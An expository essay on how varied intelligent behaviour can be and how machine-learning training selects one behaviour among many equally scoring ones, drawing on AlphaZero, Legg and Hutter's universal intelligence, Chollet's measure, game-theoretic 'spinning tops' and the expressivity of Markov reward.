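# How many forms intelligent behaviour can take, and how many of them machine learning can reach

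## The question and the terms it needs

The space of possible minds is the set of all the ways something could think or behave intelligently. The phrase comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) takes it to cover the minds that evolved on earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every artificial intelligence that people might build. Researchers disagree about how varied this space is. Human thought may be one of a great many ways to be competent, or all competent minds may have to take one of a few forms. Machine learning has made the disagreement partly testable because it produces many competent systems, some of which had no human examples to copy.

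### One chess program, trained four times

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compares four training runs of the program that started from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run. In the Ruy Lopez, the position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, Black has to choose a reply. Two of the networks gave 92.8% and 88.9% of their probability to a knight move, 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. The other two gave 89.2% and 85.8% to a pawn move, 3...a6. Each network gave the other move less than 8%.

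McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, and the split did not surprise them. One of them, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, made the Berlin defence fashionable among top players. Their view is an expert judgement about two moves, not the result of a match between the four networks, so it supports only the claim that the replies are about equally good in this position.

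A behaviour is a rule that specifies what a system does in every situation it could meet. Machine-learning researchers call this a policy. For a chess program, the situations are board positions, and the rule assigns a probability to each move in every position, including positions that no game will ever reach.

A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell without nerves. In a maze with food in it, the mould grows a network of tubes and reinforces those that carry the most flow, until short paths connect the food. A navigation program finds the same sort of path by adding up distances. An observer who saw only the paths could not tell which mechanism had produced them.

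AlphaZero's mechanism is largely a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The layer sizes that McGrath and colleagues report imply about 24 million parameters in the main body of the network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. A search procedure then explores lines of play from that position, using the network to evaluate them, and returns better move probabilities.

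Training starts from random parameters and needs a numerical objective, a number to raise or lower. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, write the general form of the objective as the expected sum of rewards over time:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $r(s_{t+1})$ is the reward for reaching the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. When $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. In chess $\gamma$ equals 1, every position before the end of the game brings a reward of 0, and the final one brings 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The sum therefore equals the expected result of the game, with no term for style or resemblance to human play.

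AlphaZero's training works towards that number by way of a second one, the loss, which measures the network's errors position by position:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

In the first term, $z$ is the actual result of the game and $v$ is the network's forecast. If the forecast was 0.2 and the game ended in a win, this term is 0.64. Raising the forecast to 0.3 lowers it to 0.49. In the second term, $\pi_a$ is the probability the search gave move $a$, and $p_a$ is the probability the network gave it. Suppose there are only two moves, and the search gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the network gave them 0.3 and 0.7. The term is then about 0.95. It falls to its minimum of about 0.61 when the network's probabilities match the search's.

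Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters in small steps. At each step, the training program uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. It then repeats the process with new positions. McGrath and colleagues ran a million such steps on batches of 4,096 positions, and every 1,000 steps they switched to the latest version of the network to generate new games. For roughly the first 25,000 steps, the network gave White's twenty possible first moves almost equal probability. The common human opening 1. e4 then became established within about 10,000 steps.

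A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from adjusting parameters to improve a numerical objective. For example, no engineer programmed the Berlin defence into the two runs that play it.

### Imitation, prediction and reward

Objectives differ in where the standard of success comes from. Training by imitation needs a record of what people did, such as a file of chess positions with the move a grandmaster made in each. The loss is high when the network gives the grandmaster's move a low probability, and gradient descent lowers it. A network with the lowest possible loss would reproduce the mix of moves the players in the file made, including their blunders.

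Text prediction applies the same arithmetic to writing. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Since the text already contains the correct token, nobody has to label anything, and training can use a large part of what people have written. A language model trained only this way is called a base model.

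In training by reward, the system acts, something scores the outcome (the rules of chess, a program that checks proofs, a person's rating), and training makes the actions that led to high scores more probable. The system has to discover those actions itself because it has no answer to copy. AlphaZero combines imitation with reward. Its network imitates moves chosen by its own search, and the reward enters through the result $z$. Large language models combine the two in stages. Developers usually train them on text first and on rewards afterwards, so even a model with a great deal of reward training starts from human writing.

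Imitation and text prediction train a model to reproduce what people have done or written. A reward specifies only a result, so a model trained with one may reach that result by a method no person has used.

### Sloman's programme

Sloman set out the study of such possibilities in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reports that he rejected a traditional philosophical approach, which looks for the line between things with minds and things without, because behaving systems plainly include more than one sort of mind. He wanted researchers to examine how systems resemble and differ from one another. He also held that the space has many discontinuities, so he did not propose a smooth scale instead. He proposed two tasks: to survey what different minds can do, which is a study of behaviours, and then to explain those behaviours by the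 minds' designs, which is a study of mechanisms. By designs he meant virtual machines, in the sense that an operating system is a virtual machine whatever chips it runs on.

*What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) gives concrete examples of the discontinuities. Making a system faster moves it smoothly through the space, but giving it a notation that lets structures nest without limit is a jump, because gradually raising a limit on depth never removes it. Moving from a reactive design to a deliberative one is also a jump. A reactive system produces each response as soon as its trigger appears, as Sloman presumed insects do, whereas a deliberative system represents several possible actions and compares them before carrying any out.

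AlphaZero gives some idea of how much such a step can improve play, and of how blurred the step can be. Zahavy and colleagues report that play is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when the network picks moves without the search, which is roughly the gap between a grandmaster and an ordinary club player. But McGrath and colleagues found evidence that the network computes at least one move ahead by itself, so it is not purely reactive. Two designs that are clearly distinct in a diagram may be much less distinct as trained networks.

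In the 1996 talk, Sloman also described a "design space" of possible designs for behaving systems and a "niche space" of the sets of requirements a design might have to meet. He wanted a study of the mappings between the two spaces, and he expected no single right design for a given set of requirements. On this view, comparing designs mostly means weighing trade-offs along several dimensions. In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. Sloman placed this test in a tiny part of niche space, because a machine could pass it easily and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely.

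Sloman's evidence for this plurality was the diversity of life, which supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Different species mostly meet different requirements, so their variety shows that many niches together have many solutions, but not whether one demanding niche has many. The four AlphaZero runs bear on that harder question because they all had the same numerical objective, which is in effect a niche reduced to one number. The runs settled on different replies in the opening, but that is a small difference, and chess is a very narrow niche. Shanahan defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and reach goals in a wide variety of environments, and by that definition AlphaZero, which mastered three board games, has very little of it. It is much less clear whether such wide requirements leave room for many designs or few. Sloman said in 1996 that not much was known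 about the space of possible architectures.

Thirty years later, researchers are still mapping the possible kinds of cognition. Solé and colleagues ask which kinds exist, which could exist but never evolved, and what limits what is possible. They place known systems in three spaces according to how each system is organised, without strictly defining cognition. These systems range from bacteria and slime moulds to brains, robots and people working with chatbots, and they form clusters with large empty regions between them.

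A region may be empty because physics rules it out, because evolution had no path into it, or because nobody has tried to build what belongs there. For systems without nerve cells, Solé and colleagues lean towards the last explanation and regard the empty regions as unrealised rather than impossible. The map cannot show which explanation is right. Its axes (spatial, computational and developmental complexity) only place systems relative to one another, and the space has no metric, so there is no measure of how large an empty region is or what share of the whole space living things fill.

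### Four questions that look like one

"How many kinds of intelligence are there?" sounds like one question, but people who ask it may want to know any of four things.

Someone who asks this question may want to know how many intelligent behaviours are possible. It is easy to show that the number is enormous. If we change a strong chess program's move in one position that never arises in play, the result is by definition a new behaviour of the same strength. Yampolskiy similarly argues that there are infinitely many minds, because we can copy a mind and replace its favourite number N with N + 1. These proofs are valid, but we learn almost nothing from them about variety in the ordinary sense.

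The question may instead be how many behaviours differ from human ones in a way that matters. The answer depends largely on the standard of difference. The AlphaZero runs fall into two groups when sorted by their reply to the Ruy Lopez, but they do not differ at this point when judged by their departure from human chess, since grandmasters play both moves. The well-known claim that human minds are a tiny dot in the space of possible minds answers this question, and it is only as sound as the measure of distance it uses.

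How many behaviours a training method can reach is a separate question. Trial and error could in principle solve chess completely, but Zahavy and colleagues explain that the game is too large for this in practice. Training instead arrives at one particular solution, near-optimal if all goes well, and limits of memory, computing power and training experience determine which one. They also describe chess puzzles that confuse strong engines but that humans, though weaker players overall, can mostly solve, which is direct evidence that such training misses some competent behaviour.

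Finally, there is the number of behaviours that people would recognise as intelligent, which depends on the observers as well as on the systems. In chess the result settles the matter, but most activities have no such test, so the judgement depends on definitions. Solé and colleagues describe a long dispute in which one side reserves the word "cognition" for systems with particular features, such as a nervous system or the handling of symbols. On the strictest version of that view, the slime mould finds its way through the maze without cognition. People can also recognise intelligent behaviour more easily than they can understand it. Sloman mentions neural networks that experimenters evolved to control robots, which worked although nobody seemed able to explain how, and Yampolskiy argues that some minds have too many states for a human to understand them fully.

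Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The range of competent behaviours could be vast even if today's training methods keep reaching the same small part of it, and new methods would then find new forms of intelligence. If competence is possible in only a few forms, no method will find many, however widely it searches. Training may already produce unfamiliar kinds of competence that people dismiss as errors because they have no independent way to check whether the behaviour works.

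## How behaviours are counted, and how many remain when they must be good

The simplest way to state the size of a space of behaviours is to count them. An alarm might have four sensors, each of which reports yes or no, and one bell that either rings or stays silent. The sensors can report 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A behaviour specifies whether the bell rings for each combination, so there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 possible behaviours. In general, a system with $n$ yes/no inputs and one yes/no output has $2^{2^n}$ possible behaviours. A fifth sensor raises the total to about 4.3 billion, and ten sensors raise it to about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

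We can also count the programs that produce behaviours. There are $2^b$ strings of $b$ bits, so programs of that length can produce at most $2^b$ behaviours. They usually produce fewer, because many strings do nothing useful and different programs can behave alike. The ten-sensor alarm has 1,024 situations, so a full table of its responses takes 1,024 bits. Fewer than one in 16 million of its possible behaviours can have a program shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly all the possible behaviours have no pattern that would let us describe them in much less space than the full table.

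Yampolskiy treats a mind as a program, of any length, that shows intelligence when run. Every program is a string of bits, and every such string stands for a whole number, so the set of minds is infinite but countable, which means one could in principle put them all in a numbered list. A simple procedure could go through the whole numbers and keep those that encode a mind, but Rice's theorem rules out any general test for whether a program shows intelligence. Yampolskiy suggests cutting off each test after an arbitrary time.

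We learn very little about a set's relative size from knowing that it is countably infinite. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because the two sets can be paired off exactly, and any finite set is negligible beside an infinite one. Yampolskiy calls the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived a small subset of the possible minds, but by this reasoning a trillion minds with nothing in common would be just as negligible. An infinite set may also contain hardly any variety. In one of his proofs, the minds differ only in how many nanoseconds they wait after each step of computation.

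### Weights and maps

A measure avoids the problem with infinity by giving each part of the space a weight, since infinitely many weights can add up to a finite total. A common choice gives a program of length $l$ bits the weight $2^{-l}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

Weighting behaviours by description length can greatly change their shares. Plain counting gives every behaviour of the four-sensor alarm the same share, 1/65,536. If some programming language can express "ring when the first sensor reports yes" in five bits, that behaviour has a weight of at least 1/32, over 2,000 times its share by counting, while a patternless behaviour has far less. Description length is especially relevant here because trained neural networks also tend towards behaviours with short descriptions, though neither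 weighting is the correct one.

Both methods need a complete list of possibilities, which nobody has for animals or people. Solé and colleagues instead place known systems on axes they chose. They draw one map of systems without nerve cells and another of brains and machines. The axes of the second are computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency. On it, artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap between them and living things.

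The gap is due in large part to how the axis is defined. Solé and colleagues define agency as the degree to which a system's own choices affect its continued existence. A program that anyone can copy, pause and restart has almost none, however well it performs. The same machines would be in a different place on a map with an axis for the number of tasks a system can do.

Their third map covers pairs of humans and AI systems. The text lists human feedback control as one of its axes, but the figure caption lists human cognitive complexity. The region of rich conversation with complex machines was largely empty until language models filled it, so at least one void was due to when the map was drawn rather than to any law. These maps help identify combinations nobody has seen, but they have no metric, so they can't show how large any region is.

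*Mapping Intelligence*, by Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, describes a trade-off between completeness and empirical grounding. It compares a chart by Shanahan, which places a wide range of systems by human-likeness and consciousness without measuring either, with a plot of test scores on physical and social tasks that covers only human children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The paper proposes an atlas that would combine the chart's range with the plot's measurements.

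### What a standard of competence removes

We can learn little about intelligence from these sizes until we set a level of competence. Suppose the four-sensor alarm has one right response in each of its 16 situations. Exactly one behaviour is perfect. Another 16 make a single mistake, so 17 behaviours are right in at least 15 situations. There are 120 ways to choose two situations to get wrong, so 137 behaviours are right in at least 14.

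| Situations the alarm must get right | Behaviours that pass | Share of all behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.0015% |
| at least 15 | 17 | 0.026% |
| at least 14 | 137 | 0.21% |
| at least 12 | 2,517 | 3.8% |
| at least 8 | 39,203 | 60% |

The behaviours that reach the chosen level make up the passing set. With a low enough standard, most of the space passes, and with the highest, only one behaviour does. In larger spaces, competent behaviours can be numerous and still make up a tiny share of the space, so they can truthfully be called either common or rare. If the ten-sensor alarm may make mistakes in up to 102 of its 1,024 situations, which is about 90% accuracy, more than $10^{142}$ behaviours pass, but they are less than one part in $10^{165}$ of the space.

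### Competence as reward across environments

Unlike the alarm, intelligence doesn't come with a list of right responses, so which behaviours pass depends on the definition, and researchers have never agreed on one. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, cites a list of 71 definitions and proposes three nested levels. Immediate intelligence means choosing the best actions here and now. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime, and full-spectrum intelligence adds much else that people have, such as language, self-awareness and feelings. Each level adds requirements, so it can remove behaviours from the passing set but not add any.

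The best-known mathematical definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They reviewed definitions by psychologists and drew out a common core, which is close to Shanahan's definition: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They give the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of what this excludes. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

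$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives actions for every possible history, so it is a behaviour in the sense used here. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. An agent adds 0.0625 to its score by collecting half the available reward in a 3-bit environment, but less than 0.001 by collecting all the reward in a 10-bit environment.

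There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, the expected answer to 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. With these weights, agents that apply the razor do well on average.

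*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. No program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a usable test.

A more damaging objection comes from one of the definition's inventors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, first prove that a standard of competence that doesn't weight environments would exclude no behaviour. If one behaviour did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, there would be a first point where the two chose different actions. One can construct an environment that, from that point on, gives full reward forever for the supposedly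 worse choice and nothing for the other. The worse behaviour does better there, which contradicts the assumption. No behaviour is therefore better than another across all computable environments, and any ranking has to come from the weights.

The weights depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on one environment. In that environment, one first action leads to full reward forever, so every behaviour that starts with it scores above 0.999. Another leads to no reward, and behaviours that start with it all score below 0.001. If these are the only two actions, an agent that acts uniformly at random has an even chance of a nearly perfect score. With a suitable machine, any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The theoretical agent AIXI is defined to get the highest possible score on its own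 machine, but it scores almost nothing on a machine that gives most of the weight to environments where its first action leads to no reward.

Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter themselves call their examples unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking a natural one. We could require that a short program be able to translate it into some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter had also pointed out that switching machines changes $K$ by no more than a constant, but $K$ is in an exponent here, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. The objection doesn't undermine the idea of performance across environments, but it does rule out a neutral figure for the size of the passing set, because that size depends on which environments someone has decided to care about.

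### Competence as efficient learning

A high score may also reflect preparation rather than ability. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that with unlimited training or built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while hardly generalising at all. He therefore treats skill as the product of intelligence, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. The measure takes into account the range of tasks, how hard they are to generalise to, and what the system started with. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts this more simply as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required.

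Suppose two systems with the same built-in knowledge both learn to solve 90% of puzzles of a new kind. One needs five examples and the other needs five million. They end up equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the system that needed five is far more intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The ARC-AGI benchmarks put the definition into practice with abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cautions that a high score on them may reflect aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

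Chollet holds that intelligence only makes sense relative to a scope of tasks, and that a test of general AI should use humans as the benchmark and assume similar basic knowledge. This makes comparison with people fair, but it could also shrink the set of systems that pass by excluding some that learn just as efficiently in a very different range of tasks. Legg and Hutter avoid this human standard, but they have to choose a reference machine instead.

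### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation a tester could type within a fixed time. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It converses as well as a person, but Block concluded that it isn't intelligent, because it doesn't work anything out.

On Legg and Hutter's definition, the table gets the same score as a thinking person who would give the same replies, since the formula places no limits on an agent's internal workings. Leike and Hutter prove a stronger result for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. A table that stores AIXI's actions for enough early steps can score as close to AIXI as one likes, because the later steps count for very little. If each step counts 95% as much as the one before, the first 90 steps carry 99% of the total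 value. Even with only two possible signals from the environment at each step, a table covering them needs about $10^{27}$ rows. The table exists as a mathematical object, but AIXI is uncomputable, so no general method can work out its entries.

Chollet's definition gives Block's machine a very low score, because whoever filled in the table supplied all of its skill in advance. A tester couldn't discover this from the conversation. A large enough table also contains good replies for a session in which the tester teaches the machine a new game, so it would appear to learn quickly even though it had learned nothing. Chollet's measure is consistent with Block's conclusion, but applying it requires knowing what the builders put into the machine as well as how it behaves.

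The dispute doesn't affect a count of behaviours, because the table and the person who gives the same replies have the same behaviour, produced by different mechanisms. Anyone who wants to exclude tables can limit the length of the program. A table for the four-sensor alarm needs only 16 bits, but each additional sensor doubles its size, so a table for forty sensors needs about a trillion bits. A program of modest size that handles that many situations well has to exploit some regularity in them, which is at least closer to what people mean by thinking.

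### Spinning tops

Games avoid the problem of the reference machine because their rules fix what counts as success. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) used games to study how strategies interact at different levels of skill. A strategy here is a deterministic behaviour that gives one move for each position the player may face.

Even tic-tac-toe has about $10^{567}$ strategies. Strategies are counted by adding over the player's options and multiplying over the opponent's, because a strategy needs an answer to every reply. For example, if a player has three opening moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the player then has two moves, each opening allows 2 × 2 = 4 continuations, so there are 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 strategies. In tic-tac-toe this gives about $10^{124}$ strategies for one side and $10^{443}$ for the other, which are multiplied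 to get the total because a complete player needs one of each. Two strategies count as different only if they would play differently against some opponent, so choices at positions that never arise in play don't add to the total.

Strategies can't always be ranked from weak to strong, because they can beat one another in a cycle. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, a cycle of length three. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is the strength of a strategy and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The shape comes to a point at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, widens in the middle and narrows again towards the best play.

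Their main theorem concerns the wide part. They call a game $n$-bit communicative if each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through moves before a win or a loss becomes unreachable. In such a game, for any consistent table of wins, draws and losses among $\lfloor 2^n \rfloor$ players, some set of strategies produces exactly those results. The proof gives every strategy a number. Each player first encodes its own number in its moves and reads the opponent's, and then both play to the result listed for them in the table. So if the table contains a cycle through all the players, the game contains a cycle of $\lfloor 2^n \rfloor$ strategies.

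Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, which is enough for any table of 47 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues divide the board into two halves of 180 points and leave the centre empty. Each player fills one half and can encode at least 1,000 bits in the order of the stones. After 360 moves, Black either resigns or plays in the centre and goes on to win, depending on the result given in the table. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. For ten minutes of a video game such as StarCraft, the same method gives at least 36,000 bits.

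A player who spends 360 moves spelling out a number would lose to a beginner who tried to win. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the strategies in the long cycles are very weak and that people are unlikely to play them. The theorem therefore proves that Go has enormous room for cycles at some level of skill, but not that this room shrinks as players improve. They used experiments to test that.

A method called Nash clustering sorts strategies into levels. It first finds a Nash equilibrium, which in this setting is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. The strategies in that mixture form the highest cluster. The method removes them, finds an equilibrium among the rest, and repeats this until none are left. Rock, paper and scissors all fall into one cluster. If a single strength rating decided every match, each cluster would contain one strategy. The size of a cluster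 serves as the width of the spinning top at that height.

Czarnecki and colleagues applied this to nine games: Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. For each board game they generated 2,000 players from search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They had every pair play twice and removed duplicates, which left about 1,000 players. The StarCraft data came from 900 agents that DeepMind had trained for its AlphaStar project. In all nine games the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest play. On the 3×3 Go board, some clusters among the strongest strategies still had more than one member.

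Not every game has this shape. In Blotto, a game from game theory in which players secretly divide their units among several fields, the clusters kept growing with strength, because the best players must mix a great many arrangements. In almost all the simulated training experiments on the nine games, training with a small population of opponents cycled through strategies, while a large enough population led to the strongest ones. In an artificial game that consists entirely of cycles, no population was large enough to stop the cycling.

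The narrowing near the top is weaker evidence than it looks. A thousand players are a tiny sample of $10^{567}$. Most of the search programs also used their random seed only when the search stopped before the end of the game. The stronger programs searched deeper and left less to chance, so they would have resembled one another even if strong play allowed many styles. The StarCraft agents are also a skewed sample, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, because AlphaStar's training produced new agents specifically to beat earlier ones.

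Width measures cycles rather than variety. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe ends in a draw, and a player can open on any of the nine squares without giving up the draw. So there are at least nine unbeatable strategies, and in fact many more, but there are no cycles among them because none ever beats another. The size of their cluster depends on which Nash equilibrium is chosen, since any one of these strategies is an equilibrium by itself, and so is any mixture of them. Czarnecki and colleagues used the most evenly spread equilibrium, which puts all the unbeatable strategies in the top cluster. With the most concentrated equilibrium, each would have its own cluster, and the same game would narrow to a point at the top.

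### Counting the nearly best

Statisticians can measure the variety among good solutions more directly, using a Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one event. A model belongs to the set if its error is low enough, whether or not it beats the other members. The alarm's 17 behaviours with at most one mistake are a Rashomon set, and so are the 137 with at most two. In a game, the cycles can disappear among the strongest strategies even when the set of nearly perfect strategies is huge.

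How much good behaviours differ depends on the task. Any two of the 137 agree in at least 12 situations, because each departs from the same target in at most two. But if both responses are equally good in six of the 16 situations, much as grandmasters play both 3...a6 and 3...Nf6 against the Ruy Lopez, then $2^6$ = 64 behaviours are perfect, and two of them can disagree in all six.

Sixty-four behaviours also get full marks if every situation has a single right response but the examiner checks only ten of the 16 situations. In this case only one of the 64 is right everywhere, and the other 63 make mistakes in situations the examiner didn't check. We can't tell from the marks alone whether all 64 behaviours are good or only one is.

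## How training on a number picks one behaviour from many

Training produces a single behaviour, even when many others would score equally well. Which one it produces depends on what aspects of success a number can measure, how many behaviours tie for the same score, and which of those gradient descent tends to reach.

### What one number can express

Maximising a very simple reward can require a wide range of abilities. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. They hypothesise that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward.

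A weak version of this claim is trivially true, because a designer can always reward the wanted behaviour directly, for example with a point for every grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that the abilities would also arise from rewards that nobody chose for that purpose. They expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, which suggests that competence takes few forms. But they also expect different rewards in different environments to produce distinct forms of intelligence with incomparable abilities, as evolution produced echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with competent minds being either similar or varied. Its evidence in 2021 came from board games, Atari games and robotic grasping, all far narrower than the natural world, and the pebble collector is only a thought experiment.

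The reward hypothesis is an older claim, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and it concerns goals rather than abilities. It holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that lead to different histories. They ask when a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can reproduce those preferences, and prove that it can do so exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

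- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some weighted coin makes a toss between those two exactly as good as the banana.
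- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The preference may shrink or vanish, but it can't reverse.

When all five hold, the value $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

In words, it is the reward for the first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

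Each axiom excludes some goals that people might have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes down a reward function gives up incomparable goals, as justice and mercy may be. Independence excludes some goals with limits. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service that keeps average energy use under a cap. If fast trips would exceed the cap and slow trips wouldn't, the firm prefers slow trips. But if half its trips are always short and use hardly any energy, the other half can be fast without exceeding the cap, so the firm prefers fast trips for that half. Its preference between fast and slow trips depends on the rest of the lottery, which independence forbids.

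The best-known counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) concerns the fifth axiom. It has two states and two actions, which we can picture as two rooms with a red and a blue button in each. An agent passes through the left room and then the right one, pressing one button in each. The designer wants it to press each colour once, so red–blue and blue–red are acceptable, but red–red and blue–blue are not.

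Let $L_r$ and $L_b$ be the rewards for pressing red and blue in the left room, and $R_r$ and $R_b$ the rewards in the right room. Then

$$(L_r + R_b) + (L_b + R_r) = (L_r + R_r) + (L_b + R_b)$$

The left side is the total score of the two acceptable behaviours, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. Both sides contain the same four rewards, so the acceptable behaviours can't both beat the unacceptable ones. If the acceptable two tie for the best score, all four do. Discounting the second room's rewards doesn't help, because it changes both sides equally. The goal breaks the fifth axiom because changing the first press reverses the ranking of what follows. The better second press is always the colour that wasn't pressed first.

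There are 15 ways to choose which of the four behaviours are acceptable, if at least one must be. In nine of them, a Markov reward can give exactly the acceptable behaviours the top score. If the acceptable behaviours must score higher than the others but don't have to tie, a Markov reward works in 13. The two cases where it still fails are "one of each colour" and "the same colour twice". Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose members differed more from one another were less likely to have one.

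Their proofs also show that if a Markov reward separates the acceptable behaviours from the rest, one can get from any acceptable behaviour to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable one. In the button task, a single change to red–blue gives red–red or blue–blue, both unacceptable, so no Markov reward can separate the acceptable behaviours from the rest.

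In practice, designers can get round most of these limits by giving the agent more information. If a light in the right room showed which button the agent had pressed in the left one, a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour would solve the task. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. Designers can also use several numbers. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic behaviours, apart from degenerate cases. In the button task, one component could count red presses and another blue presses, and the designer could require at least one of each. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

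Ordinary rewards cannot capture some goals for which a tiny change in behaviour turns failure into success. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that under a Markov reward, a tiny change to a behaviour can only make a tiny change to its score. Suppose the goal is to press a button at least once, no matter when. An agent that presses it with a probability of one in a million at each step is certain to succeed eventually, but a discounted reward gives it almost the same score as an agent that never presses the button.

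These results concern goals that the designer can state completely. Situations in which nobody scores the system's behaviour matter more for the variety of learned systems.

### What the number leaves open

Training can leave behaviours tied, as the examiner did by checking only ten of the alarm's 16 situations. If training scores only eight of the 16, the perfect score is shared by $2^8 = 256$ behaviours, which differ only in the eight unscored situations. Scoring one more situation would halve that number, but a system that works with images or text can meet far more situations than anyone could score.

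Developers usually test a trained system on examples kept out of training. This reveals whether the system has merely memorised its training examples, but the test examples normally come from the same source, so they tend to leave out the same kinds of cases. Two systems can score equally well on the test and still behave differently on other inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

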